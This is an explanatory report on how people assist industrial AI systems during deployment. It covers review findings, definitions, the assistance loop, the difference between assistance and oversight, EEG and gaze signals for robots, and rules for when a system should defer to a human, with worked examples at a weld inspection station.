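# Human assistance to AI systems during deployment in industry, and its role in meeting safety and ethical requirements

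## What it means for people to assist an AI system in operation

Human assistance during deployment means that an AI system uses a person's perception, judgement or skill to do better than it would alone. Deployment is the stage after development and testing, when a system does real work in its production environment. For example, a warehouse robot stops over a bin of tangled parts, and a worker shows it which one to grip. A driverless car halts at a road closure, and a person in an office looks through its cameras and tells it which lane is open. In a chemical plant, monitoring software flags a pattern of sensor readings that it cannot classify, and an engineer labels it.

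The term "human assistance" comes from *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* (Ramos and colleagues, 2024), a review that sorts research on people and AI by who helps whom. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines safety-critical industries as those where a failure may cause deaths or serious harm to people, property or the environment. In some studies the machine assists the human, for instance by predicting where a worker's arm will move so that a robot can keep clear. In others the human assists the machine by labelling data, demonstrating a task or stepping into it, or checking the machine's behaviour against expert knowledge.

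Ramos and colleagues then divide human assistance by stage. During learning, engineers develop and train the model in a training environment, usually separate from the system where it will run. During deployment, the model runs inside that system, and people's abilities contribute to its performance.

### How much research the review found

Of the 91 articles in the review by Ramos and colleagues, published between 2014 and 2023, only three concern human help during deployment. One deals with workers' brain signals, one with gaze, and one with safety assessment for a deep-sea submersible. In 75 of the others the machine assists the human, and 13 concern human help during learning. Ramos and colleagues write that they retrieved only two deployment studies, but their table lists three. Three is correct, because the review's tables hold 93 entries, two articles appear twice, and the total comes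 to 91 only if all three deployment studies are counted.

The count for deployment is low partly because of how the reviewers classified the studies. One study records a user's brain response when a robot does something unwanted, which the robot can use to detect its error, but the reviewers classify it as machine assists human. They classify as learning both a navigation program that asks a human adviser for directions when it is lost and a robot that can call on a human to steer it. They also say that a driver-assistance system, which learns a path by driving it repeatedly with the driver, belongs partly under deployment. Moving all four to deployment would raise its count from three to seven, still under a tenth of the total.

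One study of wearable robots used force and movement data from the wearer's body to improve the design. Ramos and colleagues do not classify this as assistance to the machine, because the design did not draw on the wearer's expertise. By that reasoning, a person assists a machine when it uses what the person perceives, knows or can do, not when their body only supplies measurements. A brain signal can count as assistance if it carries the worker's own perception of danger.

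The search affected the result more than how the reviewers categorised the papers did. Ramos and colleagues queried five academic databases for work on collaborative intelligence, AI and safety, and kept only papers from top-ranked conferences and from journals in the upper half of the rankings. This excluded most of what industry writes about its own operations, such as engineering reports, permit applications, accident investigations and patents. A company that runs a help desk for driverless cars has little reason to describe it in a ranked journal. The search terms could also miss relevant papers. Bach and colleagues found that the literature has no single term for human-AI interaction and that some terms have several meanings, so a paper on "teleoperation" or "remote assistance" may describe exactly this arrangement without mentioning collaborative intelligence. The reviewers acknowledge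 that they analysed only a sample. Their count is fair evidence that academics have seldom studied the arrangement under this label, but weak evidence about how often factories and vehicle fleets rely on it.

### Collaborative intelligence and its rivals

The number of cases a reviewer finds also depends on how collaborative intelligence is defined. Ramos and colleagues define it loosely, as human and machine intelligence depending on each other and interacting to achieve a goal. This excludes two parties who pursue the same goal independently, but it includes many simple arrangements. For example, a camera at the end of a welding line photographs each seam, and a model sorts the images into sound and defective. When the model's confidence is too low to classify an image, the station sends it to an inspector, who marks it as sound or defective. This meets the loose definition, but other writers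 require more.

The inspector's clicks would probably fail the test in *Collaborative Intelligence* (Schleiger et al., 2024), which requires complementary abilities, a shared objective and a sustained two-way interaction. The test excludes single question-and-answer exchanges, as well as arrangements in which a person teaches the AI so that it can later do the task alone. The first exclusion covers the clicks, and the second also applies if engineers use them to retrain the model until it needs no inspector. Schleiger and colleagues searched more widely than Ramos and colleagues, including reports from outside academic publishing, but their strict definition left only 16 qualifying applications among 1,250 documents, and 13 of those were prototypes or proofs of concept. Ramos and colleagues used a looser definition but also found very few cases because their search was narrow.

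"Hybrid intelligence" has other conditions. *Hybrid Intelligence* (2021) adopts a definition from Dellermann and colleagues that requires the human and the AI together to outperform either alone, and both to keep learning from each other. *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2020) objects that requiring mutual learning excludes most systems that use both human and artificial intelligence. Its example is Teachable Machine, a tool that lets anyone train a classifier by giving it examples. The user improves the model but learns nothing new. The objection also applies to the weld inspector, who after twenty years on the line will learn little from checking another doubtful seam.

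*A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that augment human intellect instead of replacing it and reach goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. Akata, Balliet and colleagues also want people and machines to benefit each other, which they think goes beyond established human-in-the-loop machine learning. At the weld station, by contrast, the inspector mostly helps the machine. "Cooperative intelligence" is the broadest of these terms. *Cooperative Intelligence* (Sendhoff and Wersing, 2020) argues for keeping people in the loop rather than building autonomous systems. Ramos and colleagues interpret the concept as including agents that merely benefit from one another, without a common goal.

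Only the loose definition is workable for help during deployment, because help in industry is often brief and one-sided, and a stricter definition would exclude most of it. However, the loose definition leaves out the question of what the helper gets from the exchange, which the stricter ones include.

### The assistance loop

Whatever form the help takes, it follows the same loop. At the weld station it runs like this:

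1. A case arrives that the model handles badly. A new batch of steel reflects the light differently, and a seam resembles nothing in the training images.
2. A request or a signal arises. The model's confidence falls below a set level, and the station sends a help request, meaning a question or call for action that a system issues while it is working. Some systems issue no request and instead read an implicit signal, such as gaze, from a person who is not deliberately answering anything.
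3. A person perceives and judges. The inspector studies the image, and may walk to the line and tilt the part under a lamp, which the fixed camera cannot do.
4. The answer returns in a form that the software can use. Here it is one of two buttons; elsewhere it might be a path drawn on a map or a movement of a steering wheel.
5. The system acts. The station releases the part or diverts it for repair.
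6. The station records the event: the image, the model's score, the inspector's answer and the time. Engineers can later retrain the model on such records, and if a seam breaks in use, an investigator can find out who or what passed it.

Sometimes no answer comes because the inspector is on a break, the network is down, or several requests have arrived at once. The station needs a rule for what to do with the waiting part. It can stop the line, try a second inspector, act on the model's best guess, or move the part to a holding rack and continue with the next one. Engineers use the term "fallback state" for the condition a system enters when it can neither continue nor get help. Moving a welded part to a holding rack causes little disruption. A vehicle in moving traffic has no equally convenient option, because a stopped car can itself obstruct traffic.

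The loop can also fail without anyone noticing. A wrong answer passes through steps four to six just as a right one does. If the model misreads a cracked seam with high confidence, step two never happens, so the station sends no request and the inspector never sees the image.

### Assistance and oversight

That blind spot is the main reason to distinguish assistance from oversight. Assistance supplies something the system lacks, while oversight checks what the system does and can stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people are assigned to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), gives oversight a similar aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety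 or fundamental rights.

Gaube and colleagues place the people who do a job with the AI in a "task layer" and the people who watch over that job in an "oversight layer". In their hospital example, the clinicians who interpret brain scans that the AI has flagged are in the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, a change over time in the data or process that makes a trained model less accurate. By the same division, the weld inspector is in the task layer, and a quality engineer who cuts open a sample of the seams that the station passed is in the oversight layer.

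Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a related distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process then produces no output, the person is a gate, and they call the contribution constitutive. If the process runs by default and the person can only alter or halt it, the person is a switch, and the contribution is corrective. At the weld station, the inspector's role depends on the rule for unanswered requests, even when the screen, buttons and job title are the same. If the station releases a doubtful seam whenever the inspector stays silent for too long, the inspector has only a veto. If it sends unanswered seams to the holding rack instead, no doubtful seam leaves the line without the inspector's approval.

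The causal test shows what the process will do when the person is absent, but the purpose of a contribution decides whether to call it assistance, oversight or both. A robot that uses a worker's gaze to choose between two objects could still choose without it, so the gaze is an input that improves the choice rather than a gate or a switch. A compulsory signature is a gate, though it may serve only as a check. A takeover, in which a person takes control from the system, is harder to classify. Gaube and colleagues count handover to a human when the AI reaches the limits of its competence as one form of effective oversight, but the person who takes over also supplies a skill that the system lacks.

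One person often does both jobs. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver must confirm each lane change, and so acts as a gate for that decision. The same driver can override the route but need not, and so acts as a switch for navigation. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The weld inspector could likewise both answer requests and have the authority to stop the line if the station starts passing bad seams.

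Baum and Laux treat this doubling as a design problem, and the weld station shows why. An inspector who sees only the images that the model found doubtful cannot see its confident mistakes, and a steady flow of requests leaves little time to look for them. Mixing in a random sample of images that the model had passed would give the inspector a means of oversight. The inspector's judgement also needs to be independent. If the screen draws a box around the suspected crack, the model's output partly shapes how the inspector judges the seam. Baum and Laux call this coupling "hybrid intelligence", a narrower use of the term than the ones above, and they point out that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether the coupling is present.

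### Safety requirements, ethical guidelines and the claim to test

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a swinging robot arm or a cracked weld. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same crack carries more risk in a brake pedal than in a coat rack. A safety requirement is a testable condition that a machine or its users must meet to keep risk acceptably low. For example, a robot arm must stop before it touches a person, or no seam with a crack above a set length may leave the production line.

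Designers of machinery commonly follow three steps from the standard ISO 12100, which Ramos and colleagues summarise. They first try to remove a hazard or reduce its risk through the design. They then add guards or other protective measures against the remaining risk. Last, they tell the user about any risk that is still left and recommend procedures for handling it. A person who answers a machine's help requests is hard to place in these steps. The answers are part of how the machine functions, which suggests the first step, but they depend on a person's attention, as the procedures in the last step do.

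Ethical guidelines describe how people should fare, but they rarely include a threshold. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) quotes the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wants any division of work between people and AI to "leave meaningful opportunity for human choice". In industry, the corresponding idea is called Industry 5.0. *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (Vyhmeister and Castañe, 2024) traces it to a 2020 European Commission workshop and quotes an early definition that puts the worker's well-being at the centre of production. A welding line could meet every safety requirement and still conflict with this idea, for example by keeping one inspector at a screen all day, working at a pace the station sets.

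Ramos and colleagues write that human assistance during deployment can be important for ensuring that systems function properly in production, according to safety requirements and with respect for social and ethical guidelines. They make this claim in one sentence, and their accounts of the three deployment studies mention no test against a safety standard or an ethical guideline, so it remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis has three parts, which need separate evidence. Help makes a system function better if the system and the person together outperform the system alone on ordinary cases, but help that raises average accuracy could still fail to meet safety requirements or ethical guidelines. To meet a safety requirement, the person's answer has to come in time and be right in the rare cases that matter most, and the fallback state has to hold when no answer comes. Ethical guidelines also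 cover the helper, whose attention, and sometimes gaze or brain activity, the system uses.

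## Using workers' brain signals and gaze as input

Two of the three deployment studies in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* use implicit signals. One reads a worker's brain activity to detect emergencies, and the other uses gaze to find the object an instruction refers to. The worker doesn't have to stop to answer a question, which suits assembly work, where both hands are often busy. But the software has to infer what the worker perceived from a signal that also changes for many other reasons.

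### Detecting emergencies from brain activity

A worker who sees a robot about to do damage needs a free hand to press the emergency stop button. Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration*, tested whether the worker's brain activity could trigger the stop instead. They recorded brain activity with a mobile electroencephalogram (EEG) headset, whose electrodes measure small voltage changes on the scalp. The experiment involved 21 participants, ten assembly tasks and a collaborative robot, which is built to share a workspace with people. In the staged faults, the robot dropped a workpiece, crushed one against the worktable, or simulated a malfunction.

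The software examines the recording in short windows, applying a continuous wavelet transform to each. The transform compares the signal with a brief wave-shaped template, stretched to several lengths, and gives a peak wherever the two match closely. Counting the peaks reduces a noisy trace to a few numbers. A decision tree then applies a series of yes-or-no tests to these numbers and labels the window as normal or as an emergency. Engineers can read the tree's rules, for instance that more than a certain number of peaks means an emergency.

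Buerkle and colleagues compared windows of different lengths to shorten the detection time. A longer window captures more evidence, but the robot keeps moving while the signal is recorded. Ramos and colleagues report 250 milliseconds as the window length that proved reliable. A robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that time, and it travels further while the software classifies the signal and the brakes engage.

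Buerkle and colleagues describe the model's accuracies as high and found strong similarities between the brain patterns for the three faults. These similarities suggest that the tree responds to the worker's alarm rather than to the particular fault, so it might also catch faults that weren't staged in the experiment. For the same reason, it might respond to a slammed door or a colleague's shout. To find out, researchers would have to startle participants with harmless events as well as robot faults.

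The EEG system is meant to enhance existing safety systems, not replace them. *Human in the collaborative loop* (Pilacinski, Christ and colleagues, 2024), a review of brain signals and movement tracking in work with robots, explains that current safety sensors detect either a person entering the robot's workspace or a collision. Neither would necessarily react to a robot crushing a workpiece, which a worker would see at once. If the EEG system misses an emergency, the existing sensors still work as before, so the main drawback of adding it is likely to be unnecessary stops.

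### False stops over a whole shift

Software that is highly accurate in an experiment can still interrupt factory work constantly with false alarms, because emergencies are rare and it checks for them several times a second. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the study.

An eight-hour shift contains 115,200 windows of 250 milliseconds. If the model wrongly labels 1% of normal windows as emergencies, it produces about 1,150 false stops per shift, or one every 25 seconds. If one real emergency also occurs and the model detects it, only about one alarm in 1,150 is genuine, and workers would soon have good reason to ignore the alarm or take off the headset.

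Limiting false stops to one per shift would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 115,200, or about 0.0009%. By a standard statistical rule, engineers can be 95% confident that the true average is at most one per shift if no false alarm occurs in three full shifts, or 24 hours of ordinary work. The result might not hold for another worker.

This calculation assumes that the windows don't overlap and that every false alarm causes a new stop. Software may instead use overlapping windows to react sooner. If a new window starts every 50 milliseconds, the shift contains 576,000 windows, and a 1% false-alarm rate produces 5,760 false alarms. But neighbouring windows share most of their data, so one clenched jaw may cause ten false alarms in a row and stop the robot only once. The number of stops is the number of false alarms divided by the average length of a run, so runs averaging ten false alarms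 would give 576 stops.

Correlation between errors also makes it less effective to stop the robot only after three alarms in a row. With separate windows and independent errors, a 1% false-alarm rate would cause one false stop in about nine shifts under this rule. If each false alarm instead raised the chance of another in the next window to 50%, the same rule would cause about 144 false stops per shift. Waiting for three alarms also triples the time needed to collect the evidence, to 750 milliseconds, during which the arm in the earlier example moves 75 centimetres.

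Ramos and colleagues conclude that the method needs further experiments to reach the robustness and speed required for safety compliance. Certifying it as a safety function would be a separate task. If the robot slowed down for a second instead of stopping, each false alarm would disrupt the line less, and the line could tolerate many more of them.

### Using gaze to interpret an instruction

Gaze can also help when a robot has an instruction but cannot tell which object the worker means. Matching a phrase to an object in an image is called visual grounding. In *Gaze Assisted Visual Grounding*, Johari, Tong and colleagues (2021) tested this use of gaze with instructions for picking up and placing mechanical gear parts.

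Their system combines three sources of information:

1. An object detector, Faster R-CNN, finds the parts in the camera image and marks where each one is.
2. A text encoder turns the worker's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier scores how well each candidate fits the description.
3. A HoloLens 2, a headset that displays digital images over the wearer's surroundings, supplies the point in the room at which the worker is looking. The system averages these points and selects an object that has a high score and lies close to the average.

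With gaze, the system located the right object in 65% of cases in the test set, up from 26% with words alone.

Gaze helps because it adds a location to a worker's words, which usually describe a type of object. If a tray holds two small gears and two large ones, "the small gear" could mean either small one, and better language processing cannot resolve the ambiguity. The gaze point may be equally unclear, because it can fall between a small gear and the large one beside it. Together, the words and gaze identify the gear, because only one is both small and near that point.

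Suppose the worker's words give each of the two small gears a probability of 45% and each of the two large gears 5%. The gaze point gives the intended small gear 50%, the large gear beside it 40%, and the other two 5% each. Multiplying the two probabilities for each gear and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the intended gear 83%, although neither source alone put it above 50%. Combining the sources helps only if their errors differ. If the worker glances at the wrong gear and also names it, combining them raises the wrong gear's probability.

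The gain of 39 percentage points is partly due to a weak starting point. Johari and colleagues deliberately used a small set of training texts, because factories often cannot collect large ones. A better language model would benefit less from gaze data, except where the words themselves are ambiguous. Even with gaze data, the system chose wrongly about one time in three, so a robot that acted on every choice would often fetch the wrong part.

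A worker can also use gaze without words. *GEAR* (Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that fetches a part when the worker looks at it steadily. The software averages the last 15 gaze samples, which cover 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, and checks whether the average falls inside the box that an object detector has drawn around a part. The averaging filters out brief glances, since people look at many things they do not want. The robot then names the selected part aloud. Because the worker knows that a steady look will bring a part, the look is closer to a command than to an implicit signal.

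Thirty people tried the system and a touchscreen, 15 on a simpler assembly task and 15 on a harder one. On the harder task, workload scores on a standard questionnaire averaged 16.3 with gaze and 26.2 with the touchscreen, a statistically significant difference. The difference on the simpler task was not significant. Shahid and colleagues conclude that gaze can significantly enhance efficiency, especially in complex tasks, but completion times did not differ significantly in either task. Sixteen participants preferred gaze and 14 preferred the touchscreen. The robot rarely selected the wrong part, though its choice was easier than in the study by Johari and colleagues because it did not have to interpret a description.

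### Error-related potentials

When a person notices a mistake, the brain also produces a characteristic response called an error-related potential. Pilacinski and colleagues describe it as a dip in voltage 50 to 100 milliseconds after a person's own wrong response, followed by a rise. A similar dip appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after feedback about the result of a choice. People also produce error-related potentials when they watch a robot make a mistake, so the robot could use these signals to detect its wrong choices without anyone pressing a button.

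In an experiment by Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2017), summarised by Pilacinski and colleagues, a person wearing a 48-channel EEG system watched a robot choose between objects. When the software detected an error-related potential, the robot switched to the correct object. In some trials, the controller deliberately withheld the error signal from the robot. The observer then saw that the robot had not corrected its choice and produced a second error-related potential, which was easier to classify than the first. A robot could use this second signal to correct a misreading of the first.

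Unlike the emergency signal, an error-related potential occurs at a predictable time, so the software only has to check for it once after each choice the robot makes. For a robot that makes 1,000 choices per shift, that means 1,000 checks instead of 115,200. However, the response usually comes after the mistake, when the robot may already have dropped or crushed something.

Wang and colleagues (2022), also covered in the review by Pilacinski and colleagues, had the robot communicate its intention before it moved, so that the observer could react to the plan. Their software classified the responses correctly 77.57% of the time. Suppose that 50 of the robot's 1,000 choices are wrong and that this accuracy applies equally to right and wrong choices. The software would catch about 39 of the 50 errors, but it would also flag about 213 of the 950 correct choices. This may be acceptable if a flag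 only makes the robot ask for confirmation, but it would make the software useless for deciding when to stop the line.

Individual mistakes matter less if the robot learns gradually from many responses. In *Human-robot collaborative task planning using anticipatory brain responses*, Ehrlich, Dean-Leon and colleagues (2023) studied a related signal, which appears when a person expects to hand a task to the robot or take it back. They recorded it while people and an industrial robot arm took turns moving along a path on a grid. In a separate simulation, a robot used such signals to learn which of four subtasks to take on. After 17 minutes, it chose correctly about 80% of the time, even though the simulated readings were fairly inaccurate.

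### Comparing the signals

| | Emergency signal from EEG | Gaze | Error-related potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 250 ms window, plus processing and braking | 0.6–0.8 s of averaging for Shahid and colleagues | Brain response within about 0.3 s, but usually after the mistake |
| False alarms or wrong choices | A 1% rate would give about 1,150 false stops per shift | Very few for Shahid and colleagues; 35% of choices for Johari and colleagues | About 22% of responses misclassified by Wang and colleagues |
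| Calibration | Patterns differ between people | A few seconds of looking at a marker | Often intensive training for each person |
| Comfort | Headset with electrodes on the scalp | Tracking glasses or a display headset | Usually a cap with dozens of electrodes |
| If the headset slips | False stops, or no alarm at all | The robot may choose a neighbouring part | The robot may treat a mistake as correct |

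Calibration is much harder for brain signals than for gaze. Buerkle, Matharu and colleagues (2022), in *An adaptive human sensor framework for human–robot collaboration*, propose models that adapt to each worker, because people differ and the data are noisy, so the same body signal often has no single interpretation. Pilacinski and colleagues add that brain activity is so individual that results and algorithms transfer poorly between people, and that differences in head shape are a further challenge. A person's signals may also change during the day. John, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior*, examined reactions to a robot under different mental workloads, using an arithmetic task. A model calibrated on a rested worker may perform worse at the end of a demanding shift.

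Comfort affects whether workers will wear the equipment. Half of the participants in the study by Shahid and colleagues normally wore glasses and had to take them off for the eye tracker, so some of them preferred the touchscreen. Corrective lenses made for the tracker could solve this. In *Cognitive Work Protection*, Neu, Kirchner and colleagues propose putting EEG electrodes in the safety goggles that workers already have to wear, and slowing the robot as the worker's measured stress rises. They consider making the sensor comfortable and reliable the main technical challenge, but they see the privacy questions raised by such sensitive data as even more important.

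A slipped headset is dangerous when its failure looks like normal operation. A loose electrode can produce noise, which may cause false stops that people notice. It can also produce a flat signal, which the software may interpret as a sign that the worker is calm. The consequence is worse when a robot relies on error-related potentials, because it treats the absence of a response as approval. A robot that learns from these responses would then learn from its mistakes as if they were successes. Engineers can reduce the risk by checking electrode contact continuously and treating a lost signal as a fault. Bad data can occur even under supervision. Ehrlich and colleagues had to exclude one of their 12 participants because of heavily contaminated EEG signals.

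A small shift in the glasses moves the estimated gaze point, perhaps onto the next part in the tray. Contact checks would not catch this error because the result looks like an ordinary choice. The spoken announcement in the system by Shahid and colleagues gives the worker a chance to notice the error before the robot delivers the part.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on brain signals uses recordings instead of live workers. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) both use a public set of EEG recordings from 12 people who watched a real robot behave unexpectedly. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings from all but one person and tested it on the person left out, to see whether it works without individual calibration.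 They then used the classifier and the recordings to simulate human feedback for training a robot.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also uses recordings from 12 people, but with a separate classifier for each. The researchers repeated the training of a simulated robot arm with each classifier to see how much the results varied between people. Simulated feedback allows this comparison and spares volunteers from watching a robot through 250,000 training steps. However, it cannot show how a person would react to a robot that is learning from their reactions, or how the signal would change as they became tired or bored.

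Live demonstrations have been modest. CODRI's *exp at 2025* (2025) describes a conference session at which a researcher's EEG adjusted the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. *EEG-Based Empathic Safe Cobot*, an earlier and larger study by Borboni, Elamvazuthi and Cusano, used a real collaborative robot that responded to signs of fear in a person's EEG. The study included two experiments with 100 people each, but they took place in an isolated, constrained laboratory setting.

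Gaze equipment is closer to factory use, since the trackers are commercial products and calibration is quick. *RaycastGrasp* (2025) uses a wearable device to let people select objects for a robot to grasp by looking directly at them. Many earlier systems made users look at a screen showing the robot's view, and some head-mounted trackers restricted how users could hold their heads. Shahid and colleagues tested their system only in a laboratory and call for trials in more realistic settings with closely packed parts, where a small error in the gaze point matters more.

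Other researchers look for visible reactions to a robot's mistakes, and some of this work takes place outside the laboratory. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), for example, examines human reactions to robot errors "in the wild". *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) asks researchers to detect and anticipate errors from several kinds of data at once. Its organisers write that robots still struggle to detect their own mistakes reliably, especially in changing and unpredictable conditions. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 reports a brain-signal or gaze system in routine use on a production line.

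## Deciding when the system should ask a person

A gaze tracker supplies data whether or not the robot needs them, but a question interrupts a person's other work. Asking too often wastes the helper's time, while a system that rarely asks may act on its own mistakes. Engineers therefore need a rule for when the system should defer, that is, pass a decision to a person instead of making it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on models that can decline to answer back to 1970, when C. K. Chow published a rule on which many later methods build.

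### Chow's rule at the weld station

Under Chow's rule, the system asks when the expected cost of acting exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose that at the weld station a missed defect costs 100, a false rejection costs 5 and a review takes 2 of the inspector's time, all in the same illustrative unit. If *p* is the probability that a seam is defective, the station has three choices:

| Choice | Expected cost |
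|---|---|
| Pass the seam | 100*p* |
| Reject the seam | 5(1 − *p*) |
| Ask a perfect inspector | 2 |

Asking costs less than passing when 2 < 100*p*, which means *p* > 0.02. It costs less than rejecting when 2 < 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* < 0.6. The station therefore passes seams with *p* below 0.02, rejects those with *p* above 0.6, and asks a person about the rest.

A review saves the most at the point where the station, without an inspector, would switch from passing seams to rejecting them. This is where 100*p* = 5(1 − *p*), at *p* ≈ 0.048. Either choice costs about 4.76 on average there, so a review saves 2.76. A seam with a 50% chance of being defective seems more doubtful, but rejecting it costs only 2.50 on average, so a review saves just 0.50.

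If the inspector misses one defect in ten but never rejects a sound seam, asking costs 2 + 0.1 × 100*p*, or 2 + 10*p*. Asking costs less than passing the seam when 2 + 10*p* < 100*p*, so *p* > 2/90, or about 0.022. It costs less than rejecting the seam when 2 + 10*p* < 5 − 5*p*, so *p* < 0.2. The lower limit hardly changes, because few seams near it are defective. The upper limit falls from 0.6 to 0.2, because an inspector who sometimes passes a crack adds risk on seams that are probably cracked. If the inspector missed 58% of defects, the station would do better never to ask. Using the rule therefore requires measured human error rates, which a later section covers.

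*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, but the probabilities need to be accurate only near the limits. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example that assigns a loss of 1 to an error and 0.2 to a deferral. The system should then answer whenever it is more than 80% certain, so mistaking 88% for 96% doesn't change the decision. This is less reassuring at the weld station, because the lower limit there is so close to zero. Among 100 seams, a 1% defect rate produces one defect on average and a 3% rate produces three, and chance can easily hide that difference.

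### Calibration

A model's raw confidence may not match how often the model is right. Suppose the station assigns a 1% defect probability to 1,000 seams, but 4% of them are defective. Using Chow's rule with the incorrect probability, the station passes them all and lets 40 defects through at a cost of 4,000. A perfect inspector could have reviewed every seam for 2,000.

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. To check this, engineers group past cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a well-calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If a group has an average confidence of 95% but a success rate of 85%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error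 is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

Platt scaling is a common way to correct a model's confidence. Engineers use cases that the model did not train on to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, so that σ(*ac* + *b*) predicts success as well as possible, where *c* is the raw confidence and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The correction changes the reported confidence but not the model's answers.

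Calibration alone does not make a model's confidence useful. If 3% of all seams are defective, a model that gives every seam a 3% chance of being defective is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish defective seams from sound ones. Under the costs above, the station would send every seam to the inspector.

For robots, it also matters when confidence is measured, because a task unfolds over many steps. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied four models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They measured the robot's confidence as the average probability of the chosen movements and compared it with success over 500 simulated trials per set of tasks. For the models they followed through a task, this confidence was most reliable around the halfway point. Near the end, it could stay high even after an irreversible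 failure, because a model can assign high probability to its next movement after the task has failed.

Zollo and Zemel also averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of the same instruction, which cut the calibration error of one model, OpenVLA, by up to about 40%. They then sketched a rule that stops the robot when its confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task and its gripper is close to an object. In one trial the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked over a wine bottle, but in another it would have interrupted a robot that went on to succeed. These were illustrations in simulation, so they do not show how often such a rule would help in a factory.

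### Error against the share of cases handled automatically

Engineers can see what extra reviews achieve by plotting the error rate on automatic decisions against the share of cases that the system handles automatically. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the mirror image of this plot, the error-reject curve. To draw it, they sort test cases by confidence, send the least certain ones to a person and count the errors among the rest. These are illustrative results for 1,000 seams:

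| Handled automatically | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

When reviewers check the system's least confident decisions first, they catch 21 errors in the first 100 reviews, five in the next 100, and only one in the next 200. They find few errors after the first 200 reviews because the system made most of the remaining ones with high confidence, and reviewing in order of confidence finds these no faster than checking at random.

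At the weld station, the curve counts a missed defect and a false rejection as one error each, though one costs twenty times as much as the other. It also covers only the automatic decisions, so it omits any mistakes the inspector makes on the 200 difficult seams, which would raise the combined error rate. A good curve is not evidence of good calibration, because it depends only on how the model's confidence ranks the cases. A model could be 99% confident in cases it gets right 90% of the time and still produce the same curve.

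### Learning to defer

Chow's rule, as applied above, assumes that the inspector is equally good on every seam. But an inspector may easily spot a crack on the surface and be unable to see a pore inside the metal. In a method called learning to defer, the system trains on past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's answer, so it also learns when the person is likely to be right.

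Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into a classifier *h*, which labels the case, and a rejector *r*, which decides who answers. If every mistake costs 1, the loss is:

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) · 1(*r*(*x*) = 0) + 1(*m* ≠ *y*) · 1(*r*(*x*) = 1) ]

Here *x* is the image, *y* the correct label and *m* the person's answer. 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. The classifier answers when *r* is 0 and the person answers when *r* is 1, so the loss is the share of cases answered wrongly. To minimise it, the system should defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the classifier to be right about that image. For example, if the classifier has an 80% chance of being right, the system should defer to an inspector who has a 90% chance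 but not to one who has a 70% chance.

Training software cannot easily minimise this loss, because it jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add "defer" to the list of possible labels and train on a smooth substitute:

L′ = −log *q*(*y*) − 1(*m* = *y*) · log *q*(defer)

The *q* values are the model's shares for each option, and they add up to 1. The first term rewards a high share for the correct label. The second term rewards a high share for deferral, but only on cases the person answered correctly. With ideal training, the shares are proportional to the probability of each label and the probability that the person is right. In the 80% and 90% example, "sound" gets 0.8/1.9, or 42%, "defective" gets 0.2/1.9, or 11%, and "defer" gets 0.9/1.9, or 47%. Deferral has the largest share, so the system asks the person.

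A simpler approach is to train the classifier on its own, estimate the person's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the classifier is limited. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert labels the larger group perfectly. A classifier that can draw only one straight boundary compromises between the groups and may classify neither well. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one. A more flexible classifier with plenty of data would gain less from joint training.

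Later work fixed a weakness in this loss and extended the method to more than one expert. Training with the early losses could miss a perfect division of labour even when the available models allowed one. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) addresses this problem. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers a two-stage version, in which the classifier already exists and the system learns only where to send each case. This suits a factory that wants to keep a working model.

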